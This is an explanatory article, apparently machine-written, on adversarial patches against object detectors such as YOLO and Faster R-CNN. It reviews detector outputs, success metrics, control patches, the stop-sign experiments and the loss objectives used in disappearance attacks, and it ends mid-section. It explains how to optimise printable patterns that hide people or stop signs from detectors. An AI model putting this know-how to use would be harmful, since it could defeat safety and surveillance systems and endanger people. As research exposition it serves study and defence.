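# Universal adversarial patches against object detectors: how they differ from attacks on classifiers, and why they suit physical use

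## What classifiers and object detectors compute, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern whose colours are optimised to cause a computer vision model to make mistakes when the pattern is in view. It changes only one region of the picture, so it can be printed on a sticker, a poster or the front of a shirt. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 against image classifiers, which name the main thing in a picture. Within a year, other researchers had applied it to object detectors, which find people, vehicles and signs in a scene and draw a box around each one.

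A patch aimed at a detector can make it miss an object (a disappearance attack), give an object the wrong label (a label-change attack) or report an object that isn't there (a creation attack). Many patches are also universal, meaning that their makers intend one fixed pattern to work on many images, including images they didn't use to make it. All of these attacks work by raising or lowering particular numbers inside the detector.

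### One answer or a list of boxes

An image classifier turns a picture into a single vector of scores, one for each class it has learned, and the class with the highest score is its answer. With 80 classes, the output is 80 numbers. The classifier gives only one answer for a picture of a dog beside a bicycle. It also gives an answer for a picture of an empty street, because an ordinary classifier must always choose a class.

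An object detector returns a list, which can have fifty entries or be empty. Each entry has a class label, a score between 0 and 1, and four numbers that define a rectangle in the image.

A neural network usually has a fixed number of outputs, so it needs extra steps to produce a list of varying length. Most detectors score a large, fixed set of candidate boxes (also called priors, anchors or proposals) and then discard nearly all of them. YOLOv2, introduced in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) as a fast general-purpose detector, is a useful example because many of the early patch attacks targeted it. It is a one-stage detector, meaning that a single pass of one network produces the boxes and their labels together.

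The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each dimension, so a 608 × 608 pixel input becomes a 19 × 19 grid of cells, and a 416 × 416 input becomes a 13 × 13 grid. At each cell the network predicts five boxes, each of which starts from a template shape. Redmon and Farhadi found the five templates by clustering the shapes of labeled boxes in the training data. The 19 × 19 grid always produces 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 candidate boxes, regardless of what the image shows.

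Each candidate box has 85 numbers. Four are coordinates that place the box's centre within its cell and scale the template to the right width and height. One is the objectness, the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. The other 80 are class scores, which give the probability of each class if the box contains an object. Each cell has five boxes, and therefore 425 numbers, so the full output is 19 × 19 × 425. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on this output using altered stop signs.

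A candidate's score is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability. For example, a box around a pedestrian with an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9 has a score of 0.72. If something in the scene lowers the objectness to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18, even though the "person" probability is still 0.9.

Two steps reduce the 1,805 candidate boxes to the final list. The first removes every box whose score is below a chosen threshold. YOLOv2's default threshold is 0.25, but Eykholt and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments. The pedestrian with a score of 0.18 would be missing from the output at 0.25 but present at 0.1, so whether an object has "disappeared" depends on the threshold.

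The second step deals with duplicates. Several neighbouring candidates usually fit the same object about equally well, and the detector needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of } A\cap B}{\text{area of } A\cup B}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. The measure is stricter than it looks. If two squares of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, each covers half of the other, but their IoU is only about 0.33 because the overlap is 5,000 pixels and the union is 15,000.

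Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to remove duplicate boxes, which should leave one box per object. It keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box (usually only of the same class) whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. It then repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box still left.

### Two-stage detectors, and detectors without NMS

Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the best known, first find regions that might contain an object and then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine templates, in three sizes and three shapes, at every position of the shrunken image, which gives roughly 20,000 candidates for a picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. The first stage gives each candidate an objectness score and adjusts its edges, but does not assign a class. NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 then cuts the candidates to about 2,000, and in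 the paper's main tests at most the 300 best went on to the second stage.

Here, a region whose objectness score is too low never reaches the part of the network that could recognise it. One of their experiments indicates how much the ranking matters. The detector scored 55.1% on the standard accuracy measure when given only the top 100 proposals by objectness, and 44.6% when given 100 drawn at random.

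Some newer detectors, starting with DETR, do not use NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which is built on the transformer, an architecture first developed for language. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical picture. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the network learns to label all the unpaired predictions "no object". A duplicate box therefore counts as an error, so the network learns to avoid producing one.

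The YOLO family has since taken up a similar idea. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two output options. The default is a list of at most 300 detections that needs no NMS. The other scores 8,400 candidates and uses NMS, typically for slightly better accuracy. Each of those candidates has four coordinates and a set of class scores, but no separate objectness value. An attack on such a model has to work on the class scores directly, since not every current detector has the "objectness" value that older attack papers refer to. Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS.

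### Adversarial examples, faint noise and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in neural networks, using changes too faint for a person to notice.

The usual way of making one borrows the machinery of training. To train a network, a programmer computes how the error would change with a small change in each of the network's weights, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The list of those rates of change is the gradient. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. If $f_\theta$ is the network with its weights $\theta$ held fixed, $x$ the image and $J$ some number that the attacker wants to make small, such as the highest "person" score in the output, then one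 step of the attack is

$$x \leftarrow x-\eta\,\nabla_x J\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each pixel moves slightly in whichever direction lowers the score. After many steps the score can collapse, even though no single change did much.

Every attack limits which changes the attacker may make, since otherwise the attacker could paint over the whole picture. This limit determines whether the result is faint noise or a patch. In projected gradient descent, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted one after each step.

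A faint-noise attack can change every pixel, but only by a small amount, such as 8 brightness levels out of 255, so the result looks like the original photograph. The attacker must edit the image after the camera has taken it, and Eykholt and colleagues point out that this amounts to controlling the system's input. A more realistic attacker controls only objects in front of the lens.

A patch reverses the terms. Let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, and let $P$ be the pattern. The altered image is

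$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot P$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Outside the mask nothing changes. Inside it the pattern replaces the scene completely and may take any colour. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, for example, settled on patches of 100 by 100 pixels in images of 416 by 416, or about 5.8% of the picture. Anyone can see such a patch. What makes it useful to an attacker is that a printer can produce it and a person can carry it, at least if the effect survives printing and photography, which the digital optimisation alone does not guarantee.

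### What the attacker knows

The gradient step above requires the network's weights. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and often its training data. Most of the strongest published results come from this setting.

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the model's internals but may still be able to submit images and read the scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) starts from this case because many real detectors reveal scores but no gradients. The attacker can also optimise a patch on a model they do have and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

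Patches vary greatly in how well they transfer between detectors, even well-known ones. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained patches on several models and pasted them digitally onto people in photographs. A patch trained on YOLOv2 worked at least as well on a copy of YOLOv2 retrained from scratch, and it cut the accuracy of the later YOLOv3 from 81.6 to 18.1 out of 100. A patch trained on a version of Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv3's accuracy only to 57.6. Plain grey patches of the same size reduced it to 65.6 just by covering part of each person, so the Faster R-CNN patch's pattern accounted for only 8 points of the drop.

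### Average precision and attack success rate

The accuracy figures in that comparison are average precision (AP), the standard measure for detectors. To compute it for one class, an evaluator compares the reported boxes with the real objects and counts a box as correct if its IoU with an object reaches a limit, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that received a correct box. With a lower score threshold, a detector finds more objects but also reports more false boxes. AP summarises precision over the whole range of thresholds in one number, and the mean AP over all classes is called mAP. Some papers also average over several IoU limits. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses limits from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes also lower the AP.

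AP doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of an attack's success, because it can fall even when the detector still finds the person. When Wu and colleagues photographed people in patterned clothing, AP fell more sharply than the attack's success rate did, because the detectors often split a person into several partial boxes. This lowers precision, but a system that only has to detect whether someone is present might still work well.

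The attack success rate is the share of objects or frames in which the attacker's goal is met. It is easier to interpret, but papers define the goal differently. For example, a detector might box only the legs of a person wearing a patch, about 40% of the body. Under the rule that Wu and colleagues used for their photographs, this is a partial success, because a box exists but covers less than half of the person. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, would count it as a full success, because the box has an IoU below 0.5 with the true one. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) would count it as a failure, because a car that detects any part of a pedestrian can still react. Creation attacks need a different rule. In *DisPatch* (2025), such an attack succeeds if it produces a single false box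 with confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each paper counted.

### Why a control patch is needed

A patch on a person's chest hides the chest, so some of the drop in detection would happen with any piece of cardboard. An experiment has to separate this from the effect of the pattern by repeating the test with a plain or random control patch of the same size in the same place.

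The correction for covering part of the object can be large. On YOLOv2, Wu and colleagues measured an average precision (AP) for people of 63.6 without a patch, 52 with random noise, 48.0 with plain grey and 10.7 with the patch trained on that detector. Covering alone accounts for about 16 of the 53 points lost, and the pattern accounts for the other 37. For some other objects in the same study, plain grey patches lowered AP about as much as trained patches, or more. AP for aeroplanes fell from 77.5 to 2.0 with the patch trained to hide people and to 3.0 with grey patches. For motorbikes, plain grey lowered AP to 15.9, while patches trained on horses and buses lowered it only to 26.6 and 20.7.

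They also tried a subtler control with printed posters, holding the trained YOLOv2 patch upside down. It performed poorly, even though it had the same colours, shapes and level of detail. This suggests that the trained pattern exploits something specific in the detector, and that busy texture alone is not enough.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues build the control into the success rate itself. Their attack tries to suppress every detection in an image, and they compare the number of boxes under the adversarial patch with the number under a white patch in the same position:

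$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{n_i^{\text{adv}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $n_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the number of objects detected in image $i$ with the adversarial patch, and $n_i^{\text{white}}$ is the number detected with the white patch. Replacing white with another colour made no significant difference in the tests.

Suppose the success rate is measured on three images. In the first, the detector finds 5 objects without a patch, 4 with the white patch (which happens to cover one) and 1 with the adversarial patch, so the image contributes 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Comparing with the clean image instead would give 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, because it would count an object that any patch would have hidden as an effect of the pattern. In the second image, the detector finds 2 objects with either patch, which contributes 0. In the third, it finds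 3 with the white patch and 5 with the adversarial one. Since 1 − 5/3 is negative, the maximum sets this contribution to 0. The success rate over the three images is 0.75/3 = 0.25, or 25%.

The third image also shows a weakness of the formula, which counts boxes but ignores what they contain. If a patch hid two real people and produced two imaginary birds, the count would stay the same and the attack would score zero. Relabelling a person as a dog would not change the count either. The formula suits the attack it was written for, which aims for an empty list, but it would be misleading for label changes or creation attacks.

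Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, subtract the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it, and call the difference "attack gain". This excludes failures that the detector would have made anyway, for instance on a distant sign at a bad angle. But their baseline has no patch, so attack gain still includes the effect of covering part of the object.

Liang and colleagues point out that subtracting a grey-patch baseline would correct for people hidden merely by being covered, but would introduce a different distortion. Suppose a grey patch hides 40 people out of 100, and an adversarial patch hides the same 40 and 30 more. Subtraction gives 30%, although the pattern hid half of the 60 people the detector could still find under the grey patch. Their measure keeps only the images in which the detector still finds the person under a grey patch, and reports the share of those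 in which the adversarial patch makes it fail, here 50%. They add that covering hurts the most precise detectors most, because a tight box loses its overlap more easily than a loose one, so raw success rates can make a good detector look fragile.

Even on this stricter count, current detectors do badly against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. Liang and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each model and measured success rates of 78.3% against YOLO11s, 65.3% against YOLO26s and 61.9% against RT-DETRv2, a fast descendant of DETR. Removing NMS evidently does not protect a detector by itself. The researchers pasted the patches into the images with software and printed none of them, so the results show how vulnerable the models are to the pattern but not how much of it a camera would pick up.

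## Why fooling a detector is a different problem from fooling a classifier

Wu and colleagues report a widespread belief that detectors are much harder to fool than classifiers. In their work on altered stop signs, Eykholt and colleagues name four differences that could make detectors harder to fool. A detector must decide whether an object is present, whereas a classifier's input is assumed to contain one. A detector also scores many candidate boxes for each object, and any one of them can produce a detection. The object may appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. Finally, a detector processes the object's surroundings, which may help it recognise the object. Some of these differences make the attack harder, while others mainly give the attacker more possible targets.

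### How the toaster patch beats a classifier

The original adversarial patch relied on the fact that a classifier gives each image a single label, whereas a detector labels each object it finds. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a sticker that causes classifiers to label an image "toaster". They pasted the pattern onto many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its colours to raise the average log-probability of that class. In a demonstration, VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

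The banana was still in plain view. The sticker worked because the classes compete. A classifier typically converts its raw class scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so one class can gain only if others lose. Suppose the banana has a raw score of 8 and the toaster a raw score of 2. If we ignore all other classes, the banana's probability is 99.8%. Now a patch raises the toaster's score to 13. The toaster's probability becomes 99.3% and the banana's drops to 0.7%, even though the banana's score is still 8.

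Brown and colleagues gave much the same explanation. Training counts only one label per picture as correct, so a classifier learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, inserted in the same way, worked far less well. They also predicted that a detector would label the patch a toaster without changing its output for the rest of the picture. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, likewise attribute part of the attack's success to the rule of one class per image.

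In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, and the detector still recognised all the objects in the scene. Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions, and they thought the patch failed because these were far more targets than it could affect.

The observation fits Brown and colleagues' prediction, but it's weak evidence for the explanation. Liu and colleagues show one example picture and give no success rate. The patch had been optimised on classifiers, so their test changed the network as well as the task. The detectors in their main experiments had only 20 classes, and "toaster" wasn't one of them. The figure of 20,000 is the number of candidates before filtering, and most of those never reach the stage that assigns classes.

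A simpler explanation is that the toaster patch wasn't designed to suppress other detections. A detector gives the banana its own boxes and scores, and a confident toaster detection elsewhere in the image doesn't lower them. When Liu and colleagues optimised a patch against Faster R-CNN itself, mAP fell from 75.1% to about 1%, so the number of regions alone evidently didn't protect the detector. The attack was only digital, however, and Lee and Kolter point out that the patch used colour values outside the valid range.

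### Deciding whether an object is present

An attack on a classifier has to make a wrong class score higher than the right one, whereas an attack that hides an object from a detector only has to push the right class's score below the threshold.

In a detector such as YOLOv2, the attacker can also lower a box's score through either its objectness or its class probability, because the score is the product of the two. If the pedestrian's box has an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9, getting the score below a threshold of 0.25 means pushing the objectness below 0.28, the class probability below 0.31, or both just below 0.5. Having two factors to work on helps an attacker who wants to hide something. Eykholt and colleagues count the need to control both numbers as a difficulty, which is right for an attacker who wants to change a label, since the objectness has to stay high while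 one particular wrong class takes over.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attack can stop a detector from recognising an object far more often than it makes the detector report a chosen wrong one. The researchers printed a stop sign in colours optimised to make Faster R-CNN report a person, and filmed it from an approaching car. In 405 video frames, the detector found a stop sign once, a person 190 times and nothing at all 214 times. The attack achieved its harder goal, a "person" detection, in only 47% of frames, but as a by-product it stopped the detector from recognising the sign in all but one.

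### Many boxes on one object

Wu and colleagues argue that detectors should be hard to fool because hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes usually overlap an object. If an attack defeats one box, non-maximum suppression (NMS) selects another to represent the object.

Suppose three candidate boxes fit the same car, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.25. Normally NMS keeps the box at 0.90 and deletes the other two as duplicates. A patch now lowers the best box to 0.10, so the threshold removes it. But the box at 0.80 no longer has a stronger rival, and it becomes the detection. The attacker has done a lot of work and the detector still reports the car, with slightly less confidence. If the patch defeats that box as well, the one at 0.60 takes its place. The car disappears only when

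$$\max_i s_i<\tau$$

where $s_i$ are the scores of all the boxes that fit the car and $\tau$ is the threshold. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) expresses the same contrast as a count of targets. A classifier has one, the whole image, and a detector has as many as there are possible proposals.

Hiding the car would be hard if each box failed independently. With 20 boxes that each fail with probability 0.9, all of them would fail together with probability $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$. To hide the car 90% of the time, the attacker would have to defeat each box about 99.5% of the time.

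But a detector computes its boxes from shared features, the intermediate numbers that a network extracts from the pixels. A pattern that corrupts those features can damage many boxes at once. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains that Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, already ran its feature-extracting network once per image and shared the result across all proposals. In YOLOv2, the five boxes of a cell all come from the same features.

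This greatly changes the chance that every box fails. Suppose that in 80% of scenes the patch corrupts the shared features and each box then fails with probability 0.999, while in the other 20% each box fails with probability about 0.5. Across all scenes, each box still fails about 90% of the time, but all 20 boxes now fail together in about 78% of scenes. If the boxes always failed or survived as a group, that figure would be 90%.

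Wu and colleagues' own results support this objection. Their maps show YOLOv2's objectness scores dropping across the whole area where a person wears a patch. They also measured a steep fall in average precision with a single pattern, which would be very hard to explain if hundreds of boxes had to fail separately.

An attacker can also optimise against all the boxes directly. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) introduced a digital attack that assigns every proposal a wrong target label. At each step, it works only on the proposals that the network still labels correctly. Chen and colleagues averaged the classification error over all the regions that reached the second stage of Faster R-CNN.

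They first had to work around NMS, which either keeps a box or discards it and so provides no useful gradient. They ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, improved the pattern against those regions, and then ran the first stage again. This is only an approximation, since every change to the pattern can change which regions survive, but it worked well enough in their tests.

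However, a box around a person's legs depends less on a patch at chest height than a box around the whole body does. This may be why the detector often still drew boxes around parts of the people in Wu and colleagues' photographs. Having many boxes makes the attack harder, but much less so than the 12% calculation suggests.

### Position and size: the dispute over stop signs

Many classifier experiments use pictures in which the object is large and roughly central. In the input to a car's detector, a stop sign may first appear as a few pixels near the edge of the frame, and seconds later as a large shape. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns failed when the sign moved from its original position in the image.

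Position alone should matter less than this suggests. Ren and colleagues' Faster R-CNN uses the same function to score candidate boxes at every location, and YOLOv2 applies the same weights in every grid cell. A pattern that works in one corner should therefore work in another, apart from effects of the image border, the surroundings and shifts smaller than a cell. Eykholt and colleagues largely solved the problem by placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation.

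Size is more difficult. At twice the distance, a sign covers only a quarter as many pixels, and fine detail disappears. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued in July 2017 that this protects self-driving cars. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 cropped images of them with three standard methods, in order to hide the signs from YOLO. Then they printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. YOLO's detection rates were as follows:

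| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in 20 smaller steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

The 20-step method more than halved the detection rate at half a metre, but had almost no effect at one and a half metres. The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still recognise the sign.

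The results at 1.5 metres are weaker evidence than they look, because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left the attack few detections to remove. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 images to fool a traffic-sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO. The one-step method lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, and by more at 1.5 metres, from 30% to 7%. Those patterns were coarser, so they were easier to see from farther away. With 30 images, a rate of 7% means two signs, but the result suggests that each pattern works best at a particular distance and that greater distance doesn't always weaken it.

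The attack itself was also weak. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their method wasn't ideal, because it pushed all of YOLO's output towards zero, including the box coordinates, when only the stop-sign scores mattered. They also didn't optimise the patterns for more than one viewing distance. Their experiments show that the attacks of the time failed on a moving camera, and they explicitly left open whether someone could build a better attack.

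A partial answer came within about a week. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) presented pictures that fooled a classifier across many sizes and viewing angles, whereas ordinary adversarial pictures failed under such changes, sometimes after a zoom of only 1.002. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) describes the method, which optimises a picture over a range of transformations. The result disproved the general idea that changes of scale defeat adversarial examples, but it did not directly address detectors, since the demonstration used only classifiers. It does show that the problem of scale also arises with classifiers when their pictures are not cropped beforehand.

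Ivan Evtimov and colleagues covered stop signs with posters and stickers that made road-sign classifiers misread them, even in video from a moving car. In October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because the researchers considered the effect too obvious to need statistics.

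They explained that Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each sign closely and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle. A detector has to find its own box, and the box rarely fits exactly, so the part of the detector that assigns the label may receive the pattern shifted by a different amount each time. An attack has to work despite all these shifts, which is one positional difficulty specific to detectors.

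The October experiment shows convincingly that a pattern can fool a classifier without affecting a detector. But nobody had optimised those signs against a detector, so the test couldn't show that detectors resist attacks designed for them. Lu and colleagues wrote that they didn't claim detectors were immune, only that there was no evidence yet of a physical object that could fool one.

Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) produced such evidence themselves. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* describes patterns that fool both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, digitally across whole video sequences and also as physical objects. They called the existence of such examples surprising, and fooling the detectors required large changes to the sign. Chen and colleagues later objected that the physical sign had so little contrast with its background that even people would find it hard to see.

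In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported that two stickers could hide a real stop sign from YOLOv2 until the camera was close. The researchers included a few results and withheld the algorithm. Their full paper in 2018 gave the method and the counts. YOLOv2 missed the sign in most frames, both indoors and outdoors.

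Chen and colleagues came closest to repeating the original driving test. In a car park, they placed a printed sign next to a real one and drove towards both from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It missed the printed sign in 404 of 405 frames with the "person" pattern, in all 445 with a "sports ball" pattern, and in all 367 with a pattern that had no target class, so a majority vote over frames would have missed it too.

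These results refute the claim that changes in distance and angle are enough to protect a detector, but several of the points supporting that claim still hold. Chen and colleagues had full access to the detector, and their patterns covered the whole red area of the sign. In their indoor tests, the patterns mostly failed at an angle of 60 degrees, which the optimisation hadn't included. Their less conspicuous versions also did much worse, and the rate at which the "person" sign was hidden or relabelled fell from 93% to 13%.

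The patterns also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues tested the sign without a target class on seven other detectors, using 15 photographs for each. Six of the detectors found a stop sign in all 15, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" sign worked better on some models, and two of the seven detected a stop sign in only one or two photographs. A detector that the attacker hasn't studied may still recognise a sign that completely fools another.

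These tests were also limited in what they could show about misread signs. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that the stop sign is the only traffic sign YOLO can detect after training on the common COCO dataset. Lu and colleagues had warned of a detector that reads a stop sign as a yield sign, but a model without a "yield" class can't make that mistake.

### Surroundings

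In their 2017 note, Eykholt and colleagues reported that patterns for detectors need a wider range of simulated conditions than patterns for classifiers. They suggested this was likely because detectors rely more on context, such as where a sign stands and which way it faces. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

Lu and colleagues' July experiment provides some indirect evidence. YOLO detected 30% of unaltered stop signs in full photographs, but only 11% after the researchers cropped the background away. They inferred that the background helps detection. But cropping also makes the sign fill the picture, which is unusual for a detector, so the drop may partly reflect the sign's size. When they photographed prints of the same cropped signs from half a metre away, against an indoor background, detection rose to 65%. Stop signs don't normally stand indoors, so the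 detector seems to have benefited from some space and contrast around the sign, not necessarily from a familiar street scene.

Context can also help the attacker. If pixels outside a box influence what the detector reports inside it, a patch outside the box can too. Lee and Kolter used such a patch to suppress detections across an image without touching the objects. A classifier that receives a whole photograph also receives the background, and the toaster sticker worked when placed beside the banana. Detectors and classifiers therefore differ in context mainly when the classifier gets close-cropped pictures.

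### Extra work and extra goals

The large number of candidate boxes and the changing size of the object make attacks harder, but the attacker faces most of that difficulty before the attack. Optimising a pattern against all the boxes, over many sizes and angles, takes computing time and often makes the pattern more conspicuous. Once the pattern works, the detector's thousands of candidate boxes offer little further protection, because they share the features that the pattern corrupts.

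A detector must also decide whether an object is present. This makes relabelling an object harder, but it also lets an attacker hide an object or invent one, and neither goal exists for an ordinary classifier. Context may help or hurt the attacker, and the experiments so far don't show which effect is larger.

They also don't show how much harder detectors are to fool overall. Wu and colleagues conclude that attacks on detectors work less reliably than attacks on simple classifiers, but their experiments didn't include a classifier. A fair comparison would use the same underlying network, scenes and patch size for both tasks, and would optimise a separate pattern for each.

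## Disappearance attacks: making a present object go unreported

In a disappearance attack, the object stays in front of the camera but is missing from the detector's final list of detections. Most early physical attacks on detectors had this goal, first with stop signs and then with people. To measure the success rate, researchers need a rule for when an object has disappeared, and the same image can count as a success under one rule and a failure under a similar one.

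### When an object counts as gone

An object has disappeared if no box of the right class both survives the detector's filtering and overlaps the object enough. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, who attack detectors that find aircraft in overhead images, write this as a formula:

$$S=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathcal{B}=\varnothing \ \text{ or } \ \max_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)<u\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

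Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of reported boxes with the object's true class, $g$ is the true box and $u$ is the overlap limit, often 0.5. The attack succeeds on an object when $S=1$.

Suppose a patch makes the detector draw a box around only the upper half of a person, at the right width. The IoU is exactly 0.5, so the person still counts as detected. If the box ended a few pixels higher, the person would count as having disappeared. If two boxes, one above the other, each covered 48% of the person, the formula would still return 1.

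*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) avoids this by requiring that no box of the right class overlap the object at all. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* applies a similar rule to pedestrians. In its tests, an existing type of patch, made on YOLOv2, hid 52% of people from YOLOv3 by the usual overlap limit, but it left at least one person without any overlapping box in only 36% of the images. The zero-overlap rule can miss successful attacks in crowds, where a neighbour's box can overlap a person the detector has missed.

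The formula also counts an object as having disappeared when the detector gives it the wrong label. If a stop sign is boxed as an umbrella, no "stop sign" box remains. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, a summary of the stop-sign work by Eykholt's team, describes a video in which YOLOv2 makes this mistake. A driverless car would not stop whether the sign was mislabeled or missed entirely, so the distinction hardly matters here.

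The distinction between a missing box and a wrong label matters when a detector mistakes a car for a truck, since another vehicle should brake for either. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues mounted screens showing adversarial patterns on a parked car. They first counted every video frame without a "car" box as a success, but some of those frames had a "bus" or "truck" box instead. They then made new patterns to suppress all three labels and counted only frames with none of them. The best success rate fell from 80% to 72%, and many of the remaining successes were still wrong labels, such as "cake" or "person". *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) avoids this ambiguity by reporting separate rates for objects without a confident overlapping box and for boxes with the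 wrong class.

The formula also does not account for why a box is missing. A person under a blanket satisfies it without any adversarial pattern. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a defence paper, excludes patches that cover the whole object, on the grounds that not even a human could detect it. Tests of patches that cover part of the object still need a control patch, because partial covering can itself reduce detection. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, plain grey squares lowered YOLOv10's average precision (AP) for people from 0.59 to 0.52, even though each square was only half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box and only about half of the people had one.

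### Why a classifier can't lose an object

An ordinary classifier has no box to lose. Lowering its "person" score only makes another class the answer, however weak that class is, so the most an attacker can achieve is a wrong label. (A designer could make the classifier reject images with a low top probability, which would give the attacker something closer to a disappearance.)

A detector can in effect classify each candidate box as "nothing here", and an attacker who wants to hide an object has to cause that result.

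Disappearance attacks minimise a different quantity from attacks on classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues explain that classifier attacks typically compare the single output vector with the attacker's target label. Because a detector outputs many scores, they had to choose which to push down.

### Which numbers the attacker pushes down

Let $o_i$ be the objectness of candidate $i$, and $c_i$ its probability for the class that the attacker wants to hide. Eykholt and colleagues minimised the highest class probability in any of YOLOv2's 1,805 candidates:

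$$J=\max_i c_i$$

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) compared this objective with two others: the highest objectness, $\max_i o_i$, and the highest product of the two scores, $\max_i o_i c_i$.

Any of these can in principle hide an object, because lowering either factor lowers the product. The product is the least demanding target because the detector compares it with its threshold.

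Lowering the objectness removes a candidate whatever its class, but lowering the class probability may only change its label, because YOLOv2's classes compete within each candidate, as they do in a classifier. Suppose a candidate has an objectness of 0.8, and a patch lowers "person" from 0.9 to 0.1 but raises "teddy bear" to 0.7. The detector no longer reports a person, but it now reports a teddy bear with a score of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

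Thys and colleagues saw this happen when one patch that they optimised on the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to overpower "person". They argue that such a patch should transfer poorly to detectors without a teddy bear class.

All three objectives also consider only the highest value in the image. At each step, the most confident candidate alone determines how the pattern changes, and the next most confident one has to wait its turn. Wu and colleagues instead add up a penalty over all candidates:

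$$L(P)=\mathbb{E}\sum_i \max(s_i+1,\,0)^2$$

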